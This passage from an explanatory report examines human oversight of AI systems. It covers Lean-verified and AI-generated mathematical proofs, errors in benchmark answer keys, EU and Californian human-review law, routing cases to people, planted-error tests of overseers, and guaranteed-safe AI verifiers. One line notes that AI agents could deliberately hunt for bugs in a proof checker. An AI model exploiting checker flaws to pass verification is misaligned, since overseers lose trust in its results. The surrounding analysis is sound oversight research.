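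The budget official could follow the players' example by drafting one district's budget herself each year before she sees the system's version. Comparing the two would keep her familiar with the programmes and might reveal a missing priority. She would learn less from this than a player learns from a game, though, because when the versions differ she cannot assume the system's is better.

There is little evidence about longer periods. The colonoscopy studies lasted between six months and about three and a half years, and individual doctors often used AI for much less time. The Go records cover five years after AlphaGo's victory, but only for people who compete without AI. These studies cannot test Bainbridge's most worrying prediction, which was about the generation that never does the job by hand. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before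 the trial began.

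## Mathematics: results that few or no people have checked

When the official's budget differs from the system's, nobody can prove which is better. Mathematical proofs should be easier to oversee, because each step either follows from earlier steps or does not, but they can still be too long or difficult for anyone to read. Mathematicians have argued about such proofs for fifty years, and in 2026 AI systems began producing many of them.

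### Proofs too long to read

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer checked that if a map containing it needed a fifth colour, some smaller map would need one too. The smallest such map therefore cannot exist. The calculations took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat them by hand.

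In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer proof of the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning they can read it from start to finish and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody had surveyed this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on the experiment of running a program on a machine that might be faulty. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument nobody can survey may still be a proof.

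The next famous case was the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills about 74 per cent of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that combined some 250 pages of text with about three gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of 12 referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. In 2003 Hales started a project to write out every step in a form that a computer could check, and his team finished in 2014.

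### What a proof assistant checks

Hales used programs called proof assistants. The best known today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a short list of logical rules. For example, it accepts the step from "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4" to "12 is even", but only if the proof has already established the first two.

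A formal proof is therefore a kind of certificate. People have to trust only the kernel, and nobody has to read the proof, whether a professor or an AI system wrote it. This helps because formal proofs can be very long. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary one. A reader of the blog reported factors of around 1,000 for some results in computer science, which would turn a 20-page paper into 20,000 pages.

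Writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI systems now do most of this work. Computational Complexity noted in September 2026 that Anthropic had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and that hardly anyone had remarked on it.

The checking program could contain a bug. Readers of the blog thought such bugs were rare and mattered mainly when somebody deliberately looked for them, but one replied that a large group of AI agents might do that. A second, independently written checker would reduce this risk. The readers thought it more likely that the formal statement would not express what the mathematician meant.

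### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone trying to prove it in Lean has to define "prime". A correct definition is that *p* is prime if *p* is greater than 1 and no number *d* between 1 and *p* divides *p*. The user accidentally reverses the divisibility condition and writes that *p* divides no number *d* between 1 and *p*.

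A larger number never divides a smaller positive one, so every whole number greater than 1 now counts as "prime". This makes the conjecture trivial, since any even number *n* greater than 2 is the sum of the "primes" 2 and *n* − 2. For example, 8 = 2 + 6. The kernel will correctly accept the proof because it is valid under the definition given.

Trying to prove that 4 is not prime would expose this mistake, because the proof should be easy but would fail. The original proof is also suspiciously short, though a misstated theorem can have a long proof too. Definitions in widely used libraries are safer than new ones, because an error in them would have broken many other proofs. Another reader of Computational Complexity warned that people who let AI write their Lean code without knowing the language do not know what they have formalised.

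Leaving out one condition can also make a hard problem easier. The Navier–Stokes problem concerns equations for the motion of fluids, and its official rules allow an outside force on the fluid only if the force is smooth, which roughly means that it varies without jumps or kinks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already made fluid equations break down with forces that were not smooth enough. A formal statement without the smoothness requirement could therefore be much easier to prove, and the kernel's checks would not reveal the omission.

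### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that this can happen, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean.

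The proof establishes statements C and D of the four in the official problem, and either one counts as a solution. In OpenAI's example, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The result does not settle whether a fluid with no outside force can break down in the same way. A reader who knows only that "Navier–Stokes has been solved" could easily believe the proof covers more than it does.

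The Lean proof also does not match the paper that OpenAI published with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result in OpenAI's paper, claims a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves. Suppose a paper says that a quantity is at most 2, and its next step needs the quantity to be at most 3, but the Lean code shows only that it is at most 5. The Lean proof may still reach the right conclusion by another route, but it does not support the paper's argument at that point.

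Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but nothing guarantees that the only version written for people to read is correct. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why fluids can break down may be studying an argument that does not work. Similarly, a plausible explanation of an AI recommendation may not describe how the system reached it.

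### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that nearly every result came from giving one agent one prompt, although some took several attempts, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*.

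About 42 per cent of the main results have formal proofs in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and promised to publish corrections while keeping the earlier versions public.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ over who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's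 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that is a poor estimate of the final error rate, because few people can have read the rest so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

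Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Even if a model rarely writes a convincing false proof, many of its apparent solutions can be wrong when most of the problems are too hard for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model really solves 350 of 4,000 problems, and that for 1 per cent of the other 3,650 it writes a wrong proof that looks right. That adds about 37 false solutions, so nearly one in ten of its apparent solutions is wrong. If it had solved 2,000 of the problems, the same 1 per cent would make only about one apparent solution in 100 wrong. With access to the failed attempts, mathematicians could estimate how often the model writes convincing false proofs.

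Checking the most important claims has been slow. The release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems. In late November, *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reported that nobody had yet verified this proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his work but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

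On 26 October, OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems and published the model's work on two of them. The third solution is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI has kept it private while five physicists decide what to do with it, so other mathematicians cannot check it for mistakes. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru repeats a newspaper report that researchers have verified this proof, but this is weak evidence for such a major claim because the site does not name the researchers or describe how they verified it.

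### Errors in an expert answer key

Human experts also make mistakes that other experts miss. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Mathematicians wrote the problems and answers, and other mathematicians reviewed them. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

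By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI believed that most of these flags were valid and had people review them before it changed the problems. Earlier estimates had been far lower. Second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI later reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of problems, and it allowed for 10 per cent to be cautious.

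| Method | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|
| Second expert review of a random sample | About 5% |
| Uncorrected errors known later | 2%, with 10% as a cautious allowance |
| AI-assisted review, before human review was complete | About a third |
| Update after human review | 42% |

The rows do not all count the same thing, because the AI-assisted review reported only fatal errors and the final figure may include smaller ones. Even so, the second expert reviews evidently missed many errors. One likely reason is that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so a reviewer may read through a solution and find it convincing without working out the answer independently.

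Publication also did not guarantee that anyone would notice a mistake. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how a reader discovered that a formula in the first public example problem made no sense, apparently before anyone else had reported it. The problem's author agreed and thanked him.

Wrong answer keys also distort joint tests of people and AI, because a person who correctly overrides the AI then loses a point. If the AI-assisted review finds errors by comparing an AI system's answers with the key, it will miss any problem on which both give the same wrong answer.

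### Whether an unexplained proof is knowledge

Suppose Lean has checked a proof, experts agree that the formal statement is right, and nobody understands why the theorem is true. A reliabilist would say that mathematicians know the theorem, because Lean's kernel is a reliable process and they have good reasons to think so. On this view, Tymoczko's experimental element is harmless. A well-tested program run on several computers is probably less prone to error than a tired referee reading 300 pages.

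Many mathematicians accept that such a theorem is true but think that the proof doesn't give them the understanding they most wanted. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that mathematics has always been about building structures and understanding them, as well as proving results. Readers of Computational Complexity debated whether solving a problem is enough to advance the subject. One pointed to Grigori Perelman, whose proof of the Poincaré conjecture introduced techniques that mathematicians have since used elsewhere. Another compared an unexplained proof to software that solves integrals, which provides no insight but is what people need if they just want the answer.

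The two sides are partly talking about different uses. Kim could use the Hodge result to simplify his work even without understanding its proof, provided the result is true. But someone who wants to prove a related theorem needs the method, so a proof that no one can follow is little help. In a statement on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called it harmful for AI companies to solve mathematical problems as benchmarks. But Michael Douglas of Harvard University said that a new era had begun on the day of the October release.

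A lack of understanding today may also be temporary. Mathematicians can study a correct proof for years, simplify it and find the idea behind it, and AI systems may help them. But they may have less reason to do that work once a machine has been credited with solving the problem.

### What referees are for

Lean can do much of the work of catching errors, but referees also judge whether a result is new, whether it matters, whether it credits earlier work and whether other people can follow it. A formal proof doesn't establish any of these things. In an exercise described by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, reviewers graded AI-written proofs much as a journal might. Some proofs were correct and new, while others were correct but strange or clunky. Some answers needed changes before publication because of mathematical errors or inadequate citations.

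Reactions to the writing in OpenAI's manuscripts have also varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them, according to Infobae. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better than before at citing other people's work. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge on related fluid equations, apologised for one of their own AI-assisted papers, which he called "AI slop". They had planned a more elegant version but published early after OpenAI heard about their progress.

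In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University says that mathematicians establish mathematical truth by consensus, often slowly. On that view, releasing hundreds of papers at once gives the community a great deal of unpaid work. If one careful review takes a week, the 719 remaining manuscripts would take one person almost 14 years. Lean proofs would shorten these reviews, but a referee would still have to compare each formal statement with the result announced in the paper. In the Navier–Stokes case, the arguments needed comparing as well.

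Someone must also answer for mistakes. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of ten earlier results, although AI had produced the arguments. It had good grounds for doing so because it had formalised the proofs in Lean. For the October manuscripts without formal proofs, it could promise only to correct or withdraw any that turned out to be wrong.

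### Why budgets are harder to specify

The budget official could use formal proofs for parts of her plan, such as the limit on how much any district may lose. A hospital could prove that a dosing program never exceeds the maximum dose for a patient's recorded weight. Like the certificate for the best plan, these proofs would cover only the model and the recorded figures.

The Navier–Stokes proof has the same limit. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real water is made of molecules, and no part of it can move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine therefore says the new result has no immediate practical consequences. Mathematicians can accept this because they asked a question about the equations, but the official is asking about patients.

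Most of what she cares about also has no agreed definition. To prove that its plan divides dialysis money according to need, the authority would first have to define need. If it based the definition on past treatment, the plan would again send less money to the district without a clinic, and the kernel would certify the plan as fair. Mathematicians can expose a bad definition of "prime" by testing it on 4, because they all agree that 4 is not prime. The official and her patients may disagree about who needs treatment most, and then they have no such test for a definition of need.

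## Proposals and laws for keeping people as final deciders

A proof cannot settle a decision when people disagree about what would make it right. Lawmakers have often responded by requiring a person to take part, but they differ on what that person must do.

### European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and the administration of justice. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

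- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

This list doesn't require a person to approve each recommendation, so an overseer on the loop with a working stop button might be enough. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

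Article 14 mainly protects the overseer's job of catching errors, but it does not specify how many she has to catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help her much, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still followed wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places too much of the duty on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a doctor must read in an hour. Organisations that use high-risk systems do have to ensure that their overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

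The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties a few days before they were due to take effect in August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so nobody will know for some years whether Article 14 improves oversight.

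Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, lists three exceptions: the person consents, the processing is necessary for a contract, or a law explicitly allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

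The word "solely" seems to let a bank escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Barot, an analyst at the French data-protection authority, interprets the ruling as finding that the bank employee's involvement was not meaningful, because employees systematically followed the score.

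On that reading, real involvement means that the person affects the outcome. This is a better standard than mere presence, but a bank with a low override rate may still meet it.

The budget official's system probably falls outside both laws. Article 22 applies to decisions about particular individuals, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not obviously include dividing money among programmes. A person refused a loan could therefore have more legal protection than 1,000 patients whose clinic lost its funding.

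### California's law on firing by AI

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system when deciding to fire or discipline employees. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer cannot use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

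SB 947's corroboration requirement may be weaker than it sounds. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reported that a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. But the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also lets the reviewer use the data behind the system's output. A California Legislature bill analysis shows that an earlier version required an "independent investigation", but the final law omits that phrase.

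Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer because her faulty scanner recorded only half of her parcels. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the same low count, while one who asks her supervisor may learn that the scanner was faulty. Both reviews appear to satisfy the law, although checking the log could not have saved her job.

The employee must receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated its output. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used, so the packer could point out the missing parcels. In a legal dispute, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and legal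 fees.

SB 947 does more to keep people responsible for decisions than to help them catch errors, because an employer must tell the worker whom to contact, but the reviewer need not look at anything new. It is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

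### Proving beforehand that oversight works

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials be free to override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

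Green's own evidence supported the first claim. In a 2019 experiment that Barot describes, people used an algorithm's score to help estimate the risk that defendants would reoffend. They did worse than the algorithm alone, could not judge how well they or the algorithm were doing, and showed bias against certain groups. Later results are more mixed. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, and a few bail judges did better than the algorithm. Oversight can therefore work in some places, so it is more important to identify them.

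Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The health authority, for example, might give 30 officials some old budget plans with known errors, publish the share of errors they caught, and ask the regional council to vote on the system.

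This would move the burden of proof from critics to the agency and make somebody answerable for the whole arrangement. However, the agency has an interest in passing its own test and can choose errors that are easy to catch. The results may also become outdated when the developer updates the system. If the test showed that people add nothing, the authority would still have to decide whether to abandon the system or run it without them, and that choice depends on how well officials would do with no system.

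Crootof and colleagues call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm lacks, say, compassion or common sense, and add a person to supply it. They assume the combination will have the strengths of both, but it may have the weaknesses of both, along with new problems such as automation bias.

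They want lawmakers to regulate the person, the machine and the organisation as one system, starting by deciding what the person's job is. They draw on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, which has long dealt with how people and machines work together. For the budget official, this would mean rules about her deadline, the files she can see, her training and whether her performance review depends on passing the budget. She needs access to the patient records if her job is to catch errors, or the ability to change the objective and have the system run again if her job is to impose values.

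Overseers seem to want clarity about their role and tasks, which was one of the main things participants asked for in the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran. Their organisation's aims matter too. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which overseers made the "correct" intervention only about half the time. The paper attributes this mainly to overseers putting their organisation's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI. Telling such overseers to be more vigilant would not help, because they were doing what they thought their employer wanted.

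### The case for a right to a human decision

A system that decides well on average can still fail someone whose case is unusual. Suppose a benefits system refuses a woman because her former employer reported another person's wages under her name. She knows this, but the system's designers could not have planned for it. A right to a human decision gives her someone to tell, and that person has to reply. Critics of opaque public decisions, such as Danaher, value this obligation to reply whether or not it improves accuracy.

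The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that people might be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, since human decisions are also often biased and hard to explain. His argument would be strong if the human reviewer had only the machine's information, but the woman brings new information, and the people who ask for a review are not a random sample.

Suppose, for example, that a system refuses 1,000 applications, 30 of them wrongly. If an official reviewed every refusal, she would see about 32 right refusals for each wrong one, so she would improve accuracy only if she were more than 32 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. Now suppose that only applicants who think their refusal was a mistake ask for a review, and that these are 20 of the 30 wrongly refused and 50 of the others. The official would have 70 cases to read instead of 1,000, and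 she would improve accuracy if she were more than 2.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one.

The other ten people who were wrongly refused never asked, just as most UnitedHealth patients allegedly never appeal. A right that people have to claim protects only those with the time, health and knowledge to claim it, so it cannot replace Green's test of the whole arrangement. The right is also needed, because an agency that passed the test would still have refused the woman.

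### Choosing among plans with different strengths

The budget official could also keep more control if the system gave her several plans instead of one. The system would leave out any plan that another plan beats on every aim and let her choose among the rest. Suppose it scores four plans on lives saved, cost and fairness. Fairness here is the treatment rate in the worst-served district as a percentage of the rate in the best-served one.

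| Plan | Lives saved | Cost | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | €2.0 billion | 40 |
| B | 840 | €1.9 billion | 60 |
| C | 820 | €1.95 billion | 50 |
| D | 600 | €1.8 billion | 90 |

Plan B saves more lives than plan C, costs less and is fairer, so the system can remove C without making a controversial judgement. None of the other three beats another on every aim, so they all stay on the list. Economists call such plans Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can improve on them in one aim without giving up something in another.

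To compare plans A, B and D, the system can rescale their scores on each aim so that the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 100. Plan A then scores 100 for lives, 0 for cost and 0 for fairness. Plan B scores 80, 50 and 40, and plan D scores 0, 100 and 100. The system uses the official's weights to combine these scores into a total for each plan.

| Weight on lives, cost and fairness | Plan A | Plan B | Plan D | Best |
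|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 80 | 73 | 20 | A |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 60 | 66 | 40 | B |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 40 | 58 | 60 | D |

The official cannot avoid this choice by asking for a better algorithm, because each of the three plans is the right one under some set of priorities. The weights also make her priorities public, so a hospice patient or a council member can object to them.

However, the weights people state depend on how the question is asked. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people gave an aim more total weight when the question split it into parts. If the authority's form listed fairness between districts and fairness between age groups separately, officials might give fairness more weight without caring about it any more than before.

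The rescaling causes another problem. Suppose somebody adds plan E, which saves 600 lives, costs only €1.6 billion and scores 40 for fairness. With the weights in the last row of the table, it scores 20 and nobody would choose it. But adding plan E doubles the range of costs, so the €200 million that plan D saves over plan A now earns half as many points. Plan D falls to 50 and plan B to 53, so B wins. The official's weights haven't changed, but the value they imply for one life has doubled from about €1.3 million to €2.7 million. She could prevent this by stating how many euros she would spend to save a life, instead of giving percentages.

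It also helps to show an official how far the weights could change before the answer did. If cost and fairness always have equal weight, plan B is best whenever the weight on lives is between about 41 and 69 per cent, so an official torn between 50 and 60 doesn't need to settle on an exact number.

A list may also leave out good compromises because of how the system searches. Suppose one plan scores 100 for lives and 0 for fairness, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 45 on both. Neither extreme plan beats the third on both aims. But whatever weights the official chooses, one of the extremes will have a weighted average of at least 50, while the compromise will always have 45. A system that builds its list by trying thousands of weights will therefore never show her the compromise. It should instead find the plan that saves the most lives while meeting a minimum for fairness, then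 repeat the search with different minimums. These searches can sometimes produce a certificate that no permitted plan saves more lives.

A search can only find plans among the options it starts from, so the official needs to be able to add her own, such as the mobile clinic. Removing plans that another plan beats on every aim also does little when there are many aims. If 100 plans have unrelated scores on ten aims, the chance that one plan beats another on all ten is 1 in 1,024, so on average at least 90 plans will remain. Somebody then has to shorten the list, which gives that person influence over the decision.

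Doctors already use this approach to plan radiotherapy, where a higher dose to a tumour usually means more damage to nearby organs. They move between efficient plans on a screen and see how each dose changes. Craft and colleagues tested this on ten patients in 2012 and found that planning took about 12 minutes on average instead of more than two hours, and that physicians preferred the resulting plans. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and doctors can calculate radiation doses far more accurately than an authority can predict lives saved. The method leaves value judgments to people but does not catch errors. If duplicated dialysis patients inflate plan A's score, plan A will look better than it is whatever weights people choose.

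### Sending only some cases to people

An organisation with thousands of decisions could let the system handle the ones it is good at and send the rest to people. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 applications, 800 easy and 200 hard.

| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 99% | 60% | 912 |
| Person alone | 90% | 85% | 890 |
| System for easy cases, person for hard ones | 99% | 85% | 962 |

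This achieves synergy without anyone having to override a recommendation. The person decides each hard case herself, with no recommendation that might sway her. She also has five times as long for each case as she would if she handled all 1,000.

All of this depends on recognising the hard cases. If the office sent 200 cases to the person at random, only about 40 of them would be hard, and the total would be about 908, slightly worse than using the system alone. Systems often sort cases by their own confidence, which fails when they are confident and wrong. Those cases never reach a person, so their errors are even less likely to be caught than if an inattentive reviewer saw them.

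One way to improve the sorting is to base it on past cases. CoDoC, a method that Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, uses them to identify the AI scores at which the AI was more reliable than clinicians. Using records from breast screening in Britain, they calculated that CoDoC would have reduced false alarms by 25 per cent and clinicians' workload by 66 per cent without missing more cancers. This calculation was retrospective, and the sorting could become wrong if the patients or scanners changed.

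The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it involved real patients. The AI's risk score helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening found more cancers with less work, but at least one radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial does not show that the AI could safely read low-risk images alone.

An office can guard against bad sorting by also sending people a random sample of the cases the system classifies as easy. If it sends 40 of the 800 and the system is 99 per cent accurate on the 800, the sample will usually contain one error or none. If accuracy falls to 90 per cent, the sample will contain about four. The office will then notice the decline, provided the reviewers can recognise the errors.

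Routing still lets people catch errors in the cases they see, but no individual is responsible for the others, which may be illegal. Under Article 22, the benefits office would need a legal basis for letting the system refuse people on its own, and in California no employer could let a system alone fire workers, even in "easy" cases. An office might let the system approve applications but leave every refusal to a person. The budget official cannot use routing because the 400 amounts depend on one another, so she has to accept or change them together.

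### Testing the overseer with planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners while they work. Software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener raises the alarm. The screener then learns that the image was a test. This lets the airport measure how often screeners spot weapons without waiting for real ones.

The tests may also keep her alert. In a laboratory search task that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Real bombs are far rarer than one in 100, and planted ones give her more reason to pay attention.

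Measuring an official's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If she finds 16 of 20, her rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. If she finds 80 of 100, it runs from about 71 to 87 per cent. She reviews only one budget a year, so the authority would have to test her on old or invented plans, and she would know she was being tested. The authority should also count how often she rejects correct figures, since an official who objected to everything would catch every planted error.

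The measured rate can also be falsely reassuring. American airports had used planted images for years when ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Some of those items may have been hidden on people's bodies, and images added to bag X-rays don't test whether screeners find such items. Organisations therefore need some tests of the whole process, like the investigators'.

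Comparing the errors that two reviewers find separately gives an estimate of how many they both missed, without anyone having to plant errors. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a set of patient records, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which would make about 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is likely if the AI system explains them away to both.

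Of all these proposals, planted errors help most with catching mistakes, because they can show when a reviewer is missing them. They also make responsibility fairer. If tests show that officials with three days catch only 20 per cent of serious errors, the council can hold the authority responsible for the deadline instead of blaming the official who signed. But planted errors can't test value judgements, such as how much pain relief matters, because there are no correct answers to check them against.

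### Approving aims and limits

In all of these arrangements, people still decide or review individual cases. They could instead approve the aims, limits and tests, and let machines act within them. The official would set a maximum cut for each district and a minimum funding level for hospices, and the system could move money every week without her approval.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, is the most ambitious version of this idea. It calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may instead give only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

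For the budget system, the specification might cap each district's average wait for dialysis at six weeks. The world model would predict how money and staff affect waits, with a margin of error. A transfer would go ahead only if the verifier could prove that every district would stay within the cap anywhere in that margin. As with Lean, the official would need to trust only the program that checks the proof.

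There is good evidence that this works for software. In 2011 Yang and colleagues fed millions of random programs to compilers, which translate code into instructions for a computer, and reported more than 325 bugs. The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had proved most of it correct, and Yang's team found errors only in the parts without a proof. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues studied three other verified systems and found 16 bugs. As the theory predicts, these came from false assumptions about the surrounding software and from mistakes in specifications and tools.

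Critics doubt that the method extends from software to the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model hospitals, bodies or economies precisely enough for a proof about the model to guarantee much about reality. A compiler works with a programming language whose rules are exact, but nobody knows exactly how money shortens a dialysis queue. The authority could make the model's margin of error wide enough to be safe, but the verifier might then be unable to approve any transfer. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building good world models and specifications is very difficult and propose using AI to help, but the official would then depend on a world model that she could not check either.

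Even so, less ambitious versions could be useful. Proving that no district loses more than 3 per cent of its money requires only arithmetic, not a model of patients. A system can also compare its predictions with what happens each week and return to the last approved plan if waits rise faster than predicted. This would limit how long a mistake could last, at least if the harm can be reversed, but it wouldn't guarantee safety.

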